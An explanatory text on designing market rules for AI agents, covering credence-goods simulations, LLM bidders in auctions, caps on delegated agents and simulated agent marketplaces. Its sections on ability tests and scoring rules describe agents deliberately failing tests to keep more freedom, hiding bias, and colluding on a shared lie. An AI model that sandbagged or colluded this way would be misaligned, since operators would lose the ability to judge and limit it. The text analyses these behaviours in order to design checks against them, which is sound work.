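A credence good is a service, such as many medical treatments and car repairs, whose buyer can't judge even afterwards what was needed. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with agents running on the now superseded GPT-5.1. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who pays whether or not the treatment works. A customer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

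Experts post a price for each treatment, learn what each customer needs, and choose what to provide and what to charge. With no institution, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they got, so the expert must charge the price posted for it. Under liability, the expert must solve the customer's problem.

In theory, verifiability doubles the market's total income. Without it, customers expect experts to provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price p, which leaves customers with 5 − p on average. Prices are whole numbers, so customers enter only if p is at most 3, and total income is 12 per round. With verifiability, competing experts post prices of 3 and 7. An expert then earns a profit of 1 on either treatment, so it has no reason to cheat, and total income is 24. Total income is also 24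 under liability.

Erlei and Meub first ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of rules and instructions. They either gave the agents no objective or told them to pursue their own payoff, fairness, or the joint payoff of expert and customer. With no institution, customers entered only when experts were maximising the joint payoff, but under liability all customers entered.

Under verifiability, experts without an objective charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which made the cheap one more profitable. A customer should therefore have expected to gain 5 − 4 = 1, less than from staying out, but all customers entered. Experts maximising their own payoff charged 5 and 9, making a profit of 3 on either treatment. Honest treatment at those prices would have been worth 3 to a customer, but no customers entered. They may have been right to stay out, because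 these experts also planned widespread fraud.

The agents then played 16 rounds, in 15 markets per condition. Prices fell and most customers entered. The table compares the results with those of a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter on people. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem. Efficiency is 0 if everyone stays out and 1 at the highest possible income. With reputation, customers can recognise experts they have dealt with before.

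| Rules | Undertreatment, people | Undertreatment, agents without objective | Efficiency, people | Efficiency, agents without objective | Efficiency, self-interested agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 73% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Verifiability reduced undertreatment and more than doubled efficiency among people, but the agents' undertreatment barely changed and their efficiency fell sharply. Reputation alone helped the agents without an objective but hurt the self-interested ones. Customers were also concentrated among fewer experts in the agents' markets, where an expert with any customers typically had about three, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets.

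The efficiency scores are less reliable than the undertreatment rates. If experts undertreat every big problem, each customer they serve adds an average of 3 to total income, which limits expected efficiency to about 0.32. Yet agents without an objective scored 0.47 with no institution while undertreating almost every big problem. Either their customers had far more small problems than the design implies, or efficiency and undertreatment were measured on different decisions. Part of the fall to 0.09 may therefore have nothing to do with verifiability. The human scores also use a different baseline, because human experts received 1.6 for staying out. Neither issue affects the undertreatment rates, and they provide no evidence that verifiability made the agents more honest.

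The instruction to the agents mattered much more than the rules. Experts told to pursue fairness or maximise the joint payoff undertreated at most 13 percent of big problems, and efficiency was between 0.75 and 0.95. But experts told to maximise the joint payoff lost money on average without verifiability and made a small profit with it.

All the agents had answered questions about the rules correctly, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failure. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers looked at price levels and ignored what the profit margins implied about the experts' incentives. Before relying on verifiability, an operator can test for this by offering a customer's agent a choice between an expert with prices of 4 and 7 and another with prices of 4 and 8. The second expert earns 2 on either treatment, so it has no incentive to provide the wrong one, and its honest service is worth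 4 to the customer on average. The first expert earns more by always providing the cheap treatment, which is worth only 1 to the customer. An agent that picks the first expert because it looks cheaper will reward the fraud that verifiability should prevent.

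## Choosing rules for agents whose aims and abilities are uncertain

An operator who sets the rules of a market usually doesn't know what the agents in it want, what they can do or what they know. She can ask them, but an agent may lie if its answer affects what it gets. She therefore needs rules that work for every type of agent she thinks she might face.

### Rules that make honesty a best response

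The revelation principle implies that a designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which honesty is a best response. If some mechanism reaches an outcome in equilibrium, a direct mechanism, in which agents report their types, reaches the same outcome with honest reports. Economists developed the principle between 1973 and 1979 (Novikov, 2026, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*).

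The proof shows how to build the direct mechanism. In the earlier auction with two agents, the winner pays its own bid and each agent bids half its value in equilibrium. The platform could instead ask the agents for their values and place the half-value bids for them. If an agent with a value of 8 reports 6, the platform bids 3 for it instead of 4. Bidding 3 instead of 4 would not have helped the agent in the original auction, so lying about its value does not help it here.

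The direct mechanism may also have equilibria in which the agents lie. Novikov distinguishes partial implementation, where some equilibrium gives the wanted outcome, from stricter kinds that concern every equilibrium. The revelation principle guarantees only partial implementation. The half-value rule also depends on the agents' beliefs. An agent that expects its rival to bid very little would want a bid below half its value, so it would report less than its true value.

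In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent's best bid then doesn't depend on what it believes others will bid. Suppose two agents value an advertising slot at 10 and 7. If both bid their true values, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding less would either leave the price at 7 or make it lose the slot. The second could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. In general, an agent with value v wants to win when the highest rival bid is below v and lose when it is above v, and bidding v achieves both.

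A rule is strategy-proof if each agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. Under such a rule, agents don't need a common prior or a forecast of one another's bids. However, a principal may still gain by giving its learning agent a false value.

Even under a strategy-proof rule, an agent has to recognise that honesty is best. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, which *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) applies to AI agents. A rule meets this standard if, wherever an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying with it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

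The sealed second-price auction fails this standard. For an agent that values the item at 10, the worst result of bidding 10 is a gain of 0, while the best result of bidding 8 is a gain of almost 10, from winning at a price near 0. To see that bidding 8 is never better, the agent has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

An ascending clock auction passes this test. The price rises from zero, each agent chooses at every price whether to stay or leave, and the last one remaining wins at the price where its final rival left. At a price of 7, an agent with a value of 10 gets 0 if it leaves and at least 0 if it stays and plans to leave at 10. Once the price is above 10, leaving gives 0 and winning would mean a loss. If two agents have values of 10 and 7, the second leaves at 7 and the first wins at that price, as in the sealed auction.

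### Language models as bidders

Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. The clock didn't show the agents when a rival had left, so it gave them no extra information. The table shows how far the average bid, or the price at which an agent left, was from the agent's value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
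| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little in the sealed auction, whereas people usually bid too much. The plan they wrote down most often was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. This plan would make sense if the winner paid its own bid, but in this auction it only risks losing a profitable slot.

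An operator who can't change the format may be able to change the instructions. The next table gives the average absolute error in sealed bids, so that bids above and below value don't cancel out.

| Text added to the rules | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
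| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| A request to consider what opponents will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

Both helpful texts explained how winning and payment work. Asking for more reasoning didn't help, and asking the models to think about opponents distracted them from a rule under which opponents don't matter. The evidence for the improvements is moderate. Both were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but neither was significant at the usual 5 percent level after correcting for all 20 texts the team tried.

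The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether a text had improved their bids. Bids improved after the statement about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans with worst-case language from 2 to 43 percent but had no detectable effect on bids. An operator should therefore judge her instructions by the bids.

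A similar explanation helped in a matching problem. Students ranked four schools. Each school provisionally held its highest-priority applicant, and rejected students moved on to their next choice. Honest ranking is best under this procedure because a rejection never hurts a student's chances at the next school. Without an explanation, the models ranked an average of 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. A short statement that rejections only redirect an application reduced this to 0.2 percent.

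Newer models have replaced all four of these bidders, and Zhu and colleagues note that models already close to honest play leave little room for such improvements. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025. In sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew its own value, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from the theoretical prediction by an average of 0.2 percent of the typical bid in second-price auctions and 0.08 percent in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o's bids differed by 8.7 and 27.6 percent.

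GPT-5-mini did much worse when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate. The winner tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, so bidders who ignore this overpay, which is known as the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini's bids were off by 15 percent under second-price rules and 30 percent under first-price rules, though each figure comes from only 30 bids. Even under second-price rules, bidding one's own estimate isn't the best strategy here, because rivals' bids carry information about the item's value. An operator who sells customer leads of uncertain quality could therefore see poor bidding even from agents that play a standard second-price auction perfectly.

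The clock auction also caused a problem that its theory doesn't cover. GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the sequence of stay-or-leave decisions, so the experiment recorded no usable clock bids from it. An agent like this may need an interface that accepts a maximum price once and then makes those decisions automatically.

Other rules can matter as much as the payment formula. In an eBay-style market with GPT-4o bidders, 63 percent of the decisive bids came in the last scheduled period when the auction had a fixed end, compared with only 7 percent when late bids extended the auction. People showed the same pattern on eBay and in Amazon's early auctions, so closing rules are worth testing with agents before launch.

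### Limiting an agent that can't be paid

Auctions use payments to make lying costly. An operator who can't charge an agent may still be able to limit what it does, an approach economists study as delegation.

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent decide how much of a warehouse to fill. The right level θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent sees it. If the agent chooses a, the retailer loses (a − θ)². The agent prefers to stock 0.2 too much, so its loss is (a − θ − 0.2)². If the retailer sets no limit, the agent chooses θ + 0.2 and the retailer loses 0.040. The agent is still worth using, because a retailer who always filled half the warehouse would lose 0.083 on average.

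Now suppose the retailer caps the level at c. The agent chooses θ + 0.2 until it reaches the cap, at θ = c − 0.2, and then chooses c. The expected loss is

(c − 0.2) × 0.04 + [0.2³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the levels at which the agent is free, and the second covers the levels at which the cap binds.

| Cap | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0400 |
| 1.0 | 0.0347 |
| 0.9 | 0.0310 |
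| 0.8 | 0.0293 |
| 0.7 | 0.0317 |

The best cap is 0.8. It binds when θ is between 0.6 and 1, where θ averages 0.8, so the cap is what the retailer would choose if she knew only that θ was in that range. For any known bias b up to 1/2, the best cap is 1 − b.

Usually the retailer doesn't know the bias either. Suppose it is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. If she could tell which, she would leave the unbiased agent free and cap the biased one at 0.6, for an average loss of about 0.037. But if she asks, the biased agent will claim to be unbiased. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this setting no menu of permissions does better than one cap for everyone, at

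1 − √(average of b²),

provided that no possible bias exceeds the cap. Here the average of b² is 0.08, so the cap is about 0.72 and the loss about 0.044. That is still much better than 0.080, the loss without a cap. The average of b² equals the squared average bias plus the variance, so the retailer should tighten the cap when she becomes less certain about the bias, even if her best guess hasn't changed.

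### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

An agent can claim any preference and can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues build this asymmetry into their model, where a "report" can be a test score or a track record as well as a statement, and an agent can imitate only a type whose tests it could pass.

This sometimes solves the retailer's problem. Suppose the unbiased agent is also the more capable one and can pass a forecasting test that the biased agent can't. The retailer removes the cap for agents that pass and sets it at 0.6 for agents that fail. The unbiased agent has no reason to fail, so the test separates the two, and the retailer's loss is 0.037, the same as if she knew the bias.

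If the biased agent is the capable one, the test doesn't help the retailer. She would like to cap agents that pass and leave the others free, but the biased agent would then fail deliberately. Because it can choose to fail, it will get at least as much freedom as agents that fail, whatever caps she sets. The best she can do with caps is therefore to set both at 0.72. Before she ties permissions to a test of ability, she needs evidence on whether more capable agents are more or less biased.

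A modified form of the revelation principle holds in this theory. A designer can limit her search to mechanisms in which each agent does best by reporting its type honestly and then following the plan it receives. The proof requires the possible imitations to be transitive, meaning that if A can pass every test that B can, and B can pass every test that C can, then A can pass every test that C can.

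The assumption that abilities can't be faked may fail in practice. An agent could pass a test because the answers had leaked into its training text, or because it called a stronger model that it won't have when deployed. If its score falls sharply when the tester writes new questions or cuts off outside tools, that suggests the test doesn't prove ability.

### Using one agent's report to check another's

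With several agents, a designer may be able to use what each one believes about the others. Suppose two sellers each have low or high costs, and their costs tend to match. A low-cost seller thinks its rival has low costs with probability 0.8, and a high-cost seller thinks its rival has low costs with probability 0.4. When a seller reports its own costs, it therefore also implies a forecast of its rival's report.

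The platform can reward the accuracy of that forecast. If a report implies probability q that the rival will report low costs, the platform pays 1 − (1 − q)² when the rival does and 1 − q² when it doesn't. If the rival is honest, a low-cost seller expects 0.84 from an honest report and 0.68 from claiming high costs. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.4. If the lie would earn the seller 4 elsewhere in the market, multiplying the payments by more than 25 makes honesty more profitable.

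Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every type of agent has different beliefs about the others, a designer can get the agents to follow any plan they can carry out. To do this, the designer scores the agents' reports against one another and adds rewards that cancel any private interest in disobeying.

The result depends on the designer being able to make rewards as large as necessary at no cost. That may be reasonable for a score used in training, but a marketplace would have to pay the sellers in money. If the two beliefs were 0.80 and 0.79 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the gain from honesty would be only 0.0001, and the platform would have to multiply the payments by more than 40,000. The designer also has to know what each type believes, because a score based on the wrong beliefs may reward lying.

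Even with the right beliefs, honesty is only one equilibrium. Suppose both sellers always claim high costs. Each then expects a score of 0.84 from claiming high costs and 0.36 from claiming low costs, so neither gains by changing its claim. A low-cost seller gets the same score as under honesty and also keeps the profit from the lie. Agents that share a model might well settle on the same lie, and the payments would not deter them.

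A related design makes each agent's reward depend on the other's action. If two agents see the same θ and the designer knows that one is always twice as biased as the other, the designer can work out both biases from the difference between their preferred actions. An agent that understood this would adjust its action to hide its bias, so the rewards must remove that incentive. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that come close to the ideal outcome, but the designer must know how the agents' biases are related. They present the scoring result as a benchmark and acknowledge that designers also want mechanisms that depend less on the details of agents' beliefs.

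### Contracts for actions the designer doesn't know about

Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a principal who knows only some of an agent's possible actions gets the best worst-case guarantee from a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the outcome. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023) add in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* that linear contracts are also the most common kind in practice.

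The guarantee comes from what the agent would have to give up. Suppose a principal knows of one action, which costs the agent 25 and brings in revenue of 100. If she pays a share s of revenue, the agent can earn 100s − 25 from this action. It will choose an unknown action only if that pays at least as much, so the unknown action must bring in at least 100 − 25/s on average. The principal therefore keeps at least

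(1 − s)(100 − 25/s).

This is highest at s = 1/2, where she is sure of at least 25.

A bonus may look cheaper but has no such guarantee. Suppose the principal pays 26 if revenue reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. With the known action, the agent earns 1 and she keeps 74. But the agent may also have a free trick that brings in 100 one time in 20 and nothing otherwise. The agent would choose the trick because it earns 1.3 on average, and the principal's average profit would fall to 3.7. Under the half share, the agent would earn an average of only 2.5 from the trick and 25 from the known action.

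The argument fails if an unknown action can do great harm, because the share guarantees the principal a minimum only when revenue can't fall below zero. Suppose another free action brings in 200 half the time and loses 1,000 the other half. If the agent had to pay half of any loss, it would avoid this action. If its payment can't go below zero, the action earns it 50 on average, twice what the known action does, while the principal loses 450 on average. Collina and colleagues note that negative payments are hard to implement, and it's unclear what an AI agent could pay with. The same problem arises when measured revenue doesn't include the harm, such as damage to a brand or to other sellers.

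A principal would therefore do better to block dangerous actions first, by restricting tools or setting spending limits, and then offer the agent a share of revenue to guide its remaining choices. She also needs evidence that the agent responds to the share. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote no better when a prompt promised an outcome they ranked highly.

### Designing without a common prior

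Another way to assume less is to replace the common prior with a record of what has happened. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) uses the example of a drug company and a regulator. The company designs a trial, the trial produces a recommendation, and the regulator decides whether to approve the drug. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, while the company wants all its drugs approved.

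Suppose first that the company and the regulator both know that one drug in three is good. Without a trial, the regulator approves nothing. If the trial reveals which drugs are good, the regulator approves one third. The company does best with a trial that recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. The recommended drugs, two thirds of the total, are then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator is willing to approve them.

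Without a common prior, the company has to use past data to forecast the share of good drugs. Camara and colleagues require these forecasts to be calibrated, which means that about a third of the drugs given a one-in-three chance of being good turn out to be good. The company then treats the forecast as the common prior, but allows for a regulator whose decisions are only approximately optimal.

That allowance matters because the trial above leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting recommended drugs. A tiny error could make the regulator reject them all, and the company would get no approvals. If the trial recommends 40 percent of bad drugs instead of half, about 56 percent of recommended drugs are good. The regulator then does better by approving them than by rejecting them, and the company still gets 60 percent of its drugs approved.

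The company can base its trials on how earlier drugs turned out, but not on the regulator's past decisions. The regulator then has no reason to make a bad decision now to get a better trial later, so it is sensible to assume that its regret will be low. But the company loses the ability to reward or punish the regulator for past decisions.

Low swap regret is not enough if the regulator has private information. An informed regulator could ignore what it knows under one kind of trial, use it under another, and still do well by a standard designed for an uninformed regulator. The theory therefore uses counterfactual internal regret, a stricter measure that also counts what the regulator loses by not using information its behaviour under other trials would have revealed. If this regret shrinks to zero and the regulator knows no more than the company, the company eventually does about as well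 as with the best single trial in hindsight. If the regulator may know more, the guarantee is weaker by an amount that depends on how much its private information could hurt the company.

Learning can take an impractically long time. One term in the error bound grows exponentially with the number of possible states and falls only with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, with ten states and forecasts in steps of 0.1, that term alone takes about 10⁴⁰ rounds to fall to 1.

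Collina and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by requiring forecasts to be unbiased only over the occasions when they would lead to a given policy and response. There are far fewer such pairs than possible forecasts. They also drop the assumption that the agent breaks near-ties in the principal's favour, by using stable policies, under which any other response either leaves the agent substantially worse off or makes little difference to the principal. The trial that recommends 40 percent of bad drugs is stable, but the one that recommends half isn't. They show how to find good stable policies for linear contracts and for persuasion with two states, such as good and bad drugs, and give a game in which none exists.

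An operator could use the same idea without the full theory. If her forecast depends on which of two nearly equal options an agent chooses, she can change the rule slightly so that the option she wants is clearly better for the agent. This also protects her against agents that choose by listing order when they are indifferent, as the models in Foster's experiment did.

### Rules for agents whose types change

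An agent's value for something can change with experience. The dynamic pivot mechanism, which Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published in 2010, extends the second-price idea to this case. In each period, the designer chooses the allocation with the highest expected total value, counting future periods, and each agent pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because of its presence in that period.

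Suppose a platform allocates one advertising slot in each of two weeks. Agent B values the slot at 7 in both weeks. Agent A values it at 6 this week. If A gets this week's slot, it learns whether its new product sells, and next week's slot is then worth either 12 or 0 to it with equal probability. Otherwise, next week's slot is worth 6 to A. Neither agent discounts the future.

If B gets the slot this week, it should also get it next week, for a total value of 14. If A gets it this week, the platform can give it to A again next week if the product sells and to B if it doesn't. The expected total is 6 + (12 + 7)/2 = 15.5. The platform should therefore give A the slot this week, although B currently values it more. If the platform instead ran a separate second-price auction each week and the agents bid only their current values, B would win both times.

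A pays 7 this week, because that is what B loses. If the product sells, A pays another 7 next week. If it doesn't, B gets the slot for free, because A no longer has a use for it.

| | This week | Next week, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 6 − 7 = −1 | (12 − 7)/2 = 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B's gain | 0 | 7/2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |

A's total of 1.5 equals the value its presence adds, since the platform could create a value of 14 without it. A does best to report honestly because its own gain rises and falls with the total value created.

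A loses money in the first week, so it will take part only if it trusts the platform to keep to the rules in the second. If the platform could see that the product had sold and then charge 11, A would expect to gain only 0.5 in the second week, less than the 1 it loses in the first. The platform therefore has to commit to the rules for both weeks in advance. A also has to look ahead, because an agent that starts afresh every week and cares only about current profit would refuse to pay 7 for something worth 6.

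The mechanism also assumes that the designer knows how types can change and that each agent's type changes independently of the others' private information. If A's test also revealed how much the slot was worth to B, A's report would affect what the platform believed about B, and the payments would no longer guarantee honesty. A developer's model update can also change an AI agent's type, and may change several agents at once. An operator should check for sudden changes in behaviour on the dates of model updates before relying on a pattern estimated earlier.

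### Mechanisms that exist only in a prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mechanisms improve the choices of language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from entries in a database of AI risks, giving each the structure of one of six two-player games. In one scenario, a prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played against itself.

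Six models also played with each of five mechanisms, in four prompt styles. Without a mechanism, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 percent of the time.

| Mechanism | What the prompt described |
|---|---|
| Messages | The players exchange non-binding messages before choosing |
| Contracts | Binding agreements fix certain actions |
| Mediator | A trusted third party privately recommends an action to each player |
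| Penalties | Binding agreements punish a player that departs from agreed actions |
| Payments | Money changes hands depending on the actions |

All five mechanisms raised the average, by between 3 percentage points (contracts) and 31 (the mediator). The gain also depended on the model. Averaged over the mechanisms, it was 4 points for GPT-5 Mini and 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

However, the team implemented every mechanism by adding text to the story. The experiment therefore measured how models respond to a description, and some results differ from what the mechanism itself would produce. In the game of Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and both do worst if neither swerves. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages. Models that read that the other side would swerve often went straight, which is the best response if the text is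 true. But a binding contract that required either player to swerve would make a mutual crash impossible.

Incentives also don't easily explain the mediator's success. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player should ignore a recommendation to cooperate, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But with the mediator, the models reached the best total in about 93 percent of cases, and prisoner's dilemmas make up 32 percent of the scenarios. If the average gives every scenario equal weight, the models must have cooperated in at least 78 percent of the dilemmas. They may have aimed for the best joint result or treated the recommendation as an instruction. Neither would make the mediator effective among sellers' agents told to maximise their own profit.

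The way the story presented the game affected the models' choices even without a mechanism. In prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, adding explicit payoffs to the stories made 14 models choose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average. When the models saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, they chose the equilibrium action 91 percent of the time. A mechanism that works in a story about a weapons treaty may therefore do little in a market where agents read a table of profits.

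Descriptions of rules are still worth testing, because real agents also learn about rules from their prompts. An operator can vary the size of a penalty and deduct it from the agent's profit to find out whether the agent responds to the incentive or only to the wording. In the two-price game, undercutting a high price gains 4, so a profit-maximising agent facing a rival that prices high should undercut when the fee for doing so is 3, but not when it is 5. If the agent stops undercutting whenever the prompt mentions a fee, it is responding to the wording, and the operator can't count on it to behave the same way once it has seen how much the fee reduces its profit.

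## Testing a prediction in simulation and in use

A prediction that sellers will "mostly price low" fits almost any result, so before running a test, the forecaster should turn it into probabilities, such as a 90 percent chance that an agent prices low in the round after its rival priced high. She should also decide in advance which result would make her abandon the prediction, because it's easy to find a reason to dismiss the test after a bad result.

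### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are usually scored by logarithmic loss, which is −ln P nats, where P is the probability the forecast gave to the action the agent took. A forecaster who gives the low price a probability of 90 percent loses 0.11 nats if the agent prices low and 2.30 if it prices high. She minimises her expected loss by stating the probabilities she believes, without exaggerating or hedging.

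Even someone who knew the exact probabilities would lose something, since the choices vary. Subtracting that unavoidable part leaves the cost of being wrong. If an agent takes an action in a share f of its choices and the forecast was p, the cost per choice is

f·ln(f/p) + (1 − f)·ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)).

This is the same measure of misfit that Zhao and colleagues used for their correlated model.

Suppose an agent plays asymmetric matching pennies with a prize of 8. It chooses Top in 96 percent of its turns as Row and Left in 17 percent of its turns as Column, close to what Claude Haiku 5.5 did without a random number tool. The Nash prediction for Top is 0.50, so its loss is 0.96·ln(0.96/0.50) + 0.04·ln(0.04/0.50), or about 0.53 nats per choice. The logit prediction is 0.84, and its loss is about 0.07 nats per choice.

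| Forecast | Loss as Row | Loss as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Logit, λ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The Nash forecast predicts Row's choices no better than a coin toss and Column's almost perfectly. Data on Row alone couldn't distinguish it from a forecast of uniform play, so the forecaster should test decisions on which her candidate forecasts disagree.

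She should also avoid certainty. A pure level-1 forecast, in which Row always plays Top, has an infinite loss the first time the agent plays Bottom. If the forecast gave Top a probability of 99 percent instead, its loss would be only 0.03.

### Baselines and held-out data

A loss of 0.07 means little until she compares it with the loss of a simpler forecast. Uniform play and the Nash equilibrium are easy baselines to obtain, and so is human data if people have played the same game. For Row, human data would have beaten every forecast in the table, because people chose Top as often as the agent did. The agent's average play in earlier games is another baseline, and it is often hard to beat.

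Human data can also help explain why a prediction failed. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* compares its simulated markets with the classic experiments on people. The agents' markets approached the equilibrium price more slowly than the human markets, or not at all, and traded less efficiently. People do reach the equilibrium under these trading rules, so the agents are a more likely cause of the failure than the rules or the theory. A forecaster who had only the equilibrium for comparison might have blamed the rules or the theory instead.

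The researcher then has to keep some data out of the fitting. She should hold out whole games rather than random rounds, because rounds from one game share a history. If she fits a predictive model on rounds 1, 2 and 4, testing it on round 3 will probably overstate its accuracy. If she wants to predict agents that run on a language model she hasn't tested, she should hold out all the data from one language model at a time. With six language models, she has only six observations of how well her predictions carry over to a new one, even if she collected thousands of replies.

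The same dependence makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose she has 100 games of 10 rounds, and any two choices in the same game have a correlation of 0.5. Her 1,000 choices then carry roughly as much information about the average as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182 independent ones. Resampling whole games instead of single rounds gives error margins that account for this correlation.

### Filling in the payoff table by simulation

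So far the payoffs came from a few lines of arithmetic. In a market where agents exchange long messages and adjust to one another for weeks, nobody can work them out on paper. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues developed empirical game-theoretic analysis for such cases. It treats whole agents as the actions in a game:

1. Pick a few candidate agents, for example the same model with an aggressive and a cautious prompt.
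2. Simulate every combination many times and record each agent's average profit.
3. Use the averages as a payoff table and find its equilibria.
4. Search for another agent that would earn more against the equilibrium population. If one exists, add it to the table and repeat.

Suppose the simulations give these profits for the agent in the row:

| | Against aggressive | Against cautious |
|---|---|---|
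| Aggressive | 0 | 6 |
| Cautious | 2 | 4 |

If a share x of sellers use the aggressive agent and sellers meet at random, an aggressive agent earns 6(1 − x) on average and a cautious one earns 2x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 2x. These averages are equal at x = 1/2, so half the sellers use the aggressive agent at equilibrium.

Replicator dynamics describe how a population might get there when sellers copy whatever has been profitable. Each agent's share grows in proportion to its profit:

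next share = current share × (its profit / average profit).

The share of aggressive sellers rises from 10 percent to 14 percent after one round of copying, 33 percent after five and 47 percent after ten. Average profit falls from almost 4 to almost 3 over the same rounds, so copying successful sellers makes the group poorer. In other games the shares may never settle, and can cycle if the payoff table is like that of rock-paper-scissors.

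The equilibrium is sensitive to errors in the table. If an aggressive agent really earns 6.5 against a cautious one, the equilibrium share is 2.5/4.5, or 56 percent. An error of 0.5 is easy to make. If profits vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3, the average of five runs has a standard error of 1.3, and an error of that size would put the equilibrium anywhere from 25 to 63 percent. Estimating the average to within 0.5 with 95 percent confidence takes about 140 runs. The forecaster should solve the game for many tables drawn from within her error margins and report the range of equilibria.

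The number of combinations to simulate grows quickly with the number of sellers. Two sellers choosing among five candidate agents can form 15 combinations, and ten sellers can form 1,001. So in practice she would simulate some combinations and estimate the results for the rest.

Lee's pricing experiment partly fills in a table of this kind. Since DeepSeek's sellers earned more than Gemini's when there were two of each, the Gemini sellers might switch to DeepSeek, which would make the market less collusive. To predict whether the last Gemini seller would switch too, a forecaster needs the profits in markets with one Gemini seller and three DeepSeek sellers.

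### A simulated market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, is the largest public test bed for this kind of work. It simulates a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent businesses. The agents can search, send messages, propose orders, pay and read what they have received. The data are synthetic and cover Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

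Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is worth twice the items' average price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the items cost $12 on average, a customer who pays $11 at a suitable restaurant gains $13, and one who pays $9 at a restaurant without the seating loses $9. The team added up these gains and losses to get consumer welfare, then averaged it over five runs.

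The baselines are well chosen, because each leaves out something an agent could learn by asking. One picks at random among businesses that offer the right items, another picks the cheapest of these, and a third picks at random among businesses that also have the right features. The upper limit is the result of picking the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

With keyword search, the commercial models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat the first two baselines. When the market supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the third baseline and came close to the upper limit. The smaller open-weight models did much worse with keyword search than with the three best matches. One of them, Qwen3-14b, did badly in both cases because it sometimes left without paying or bought from one business after another.

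Longer lists of search results made the purchases worse. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but got no better results.

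Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents' habit of taking early offers is part of the reason. The first offer to arrive won 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and market, and the third hardly ever won. The team puts the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was 4.5 times (60 percent against 13.3 percent). The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices. If sellers' agents learned that buyers' agents favour early offers, they would have more reason to answer fast than to offer a better price.

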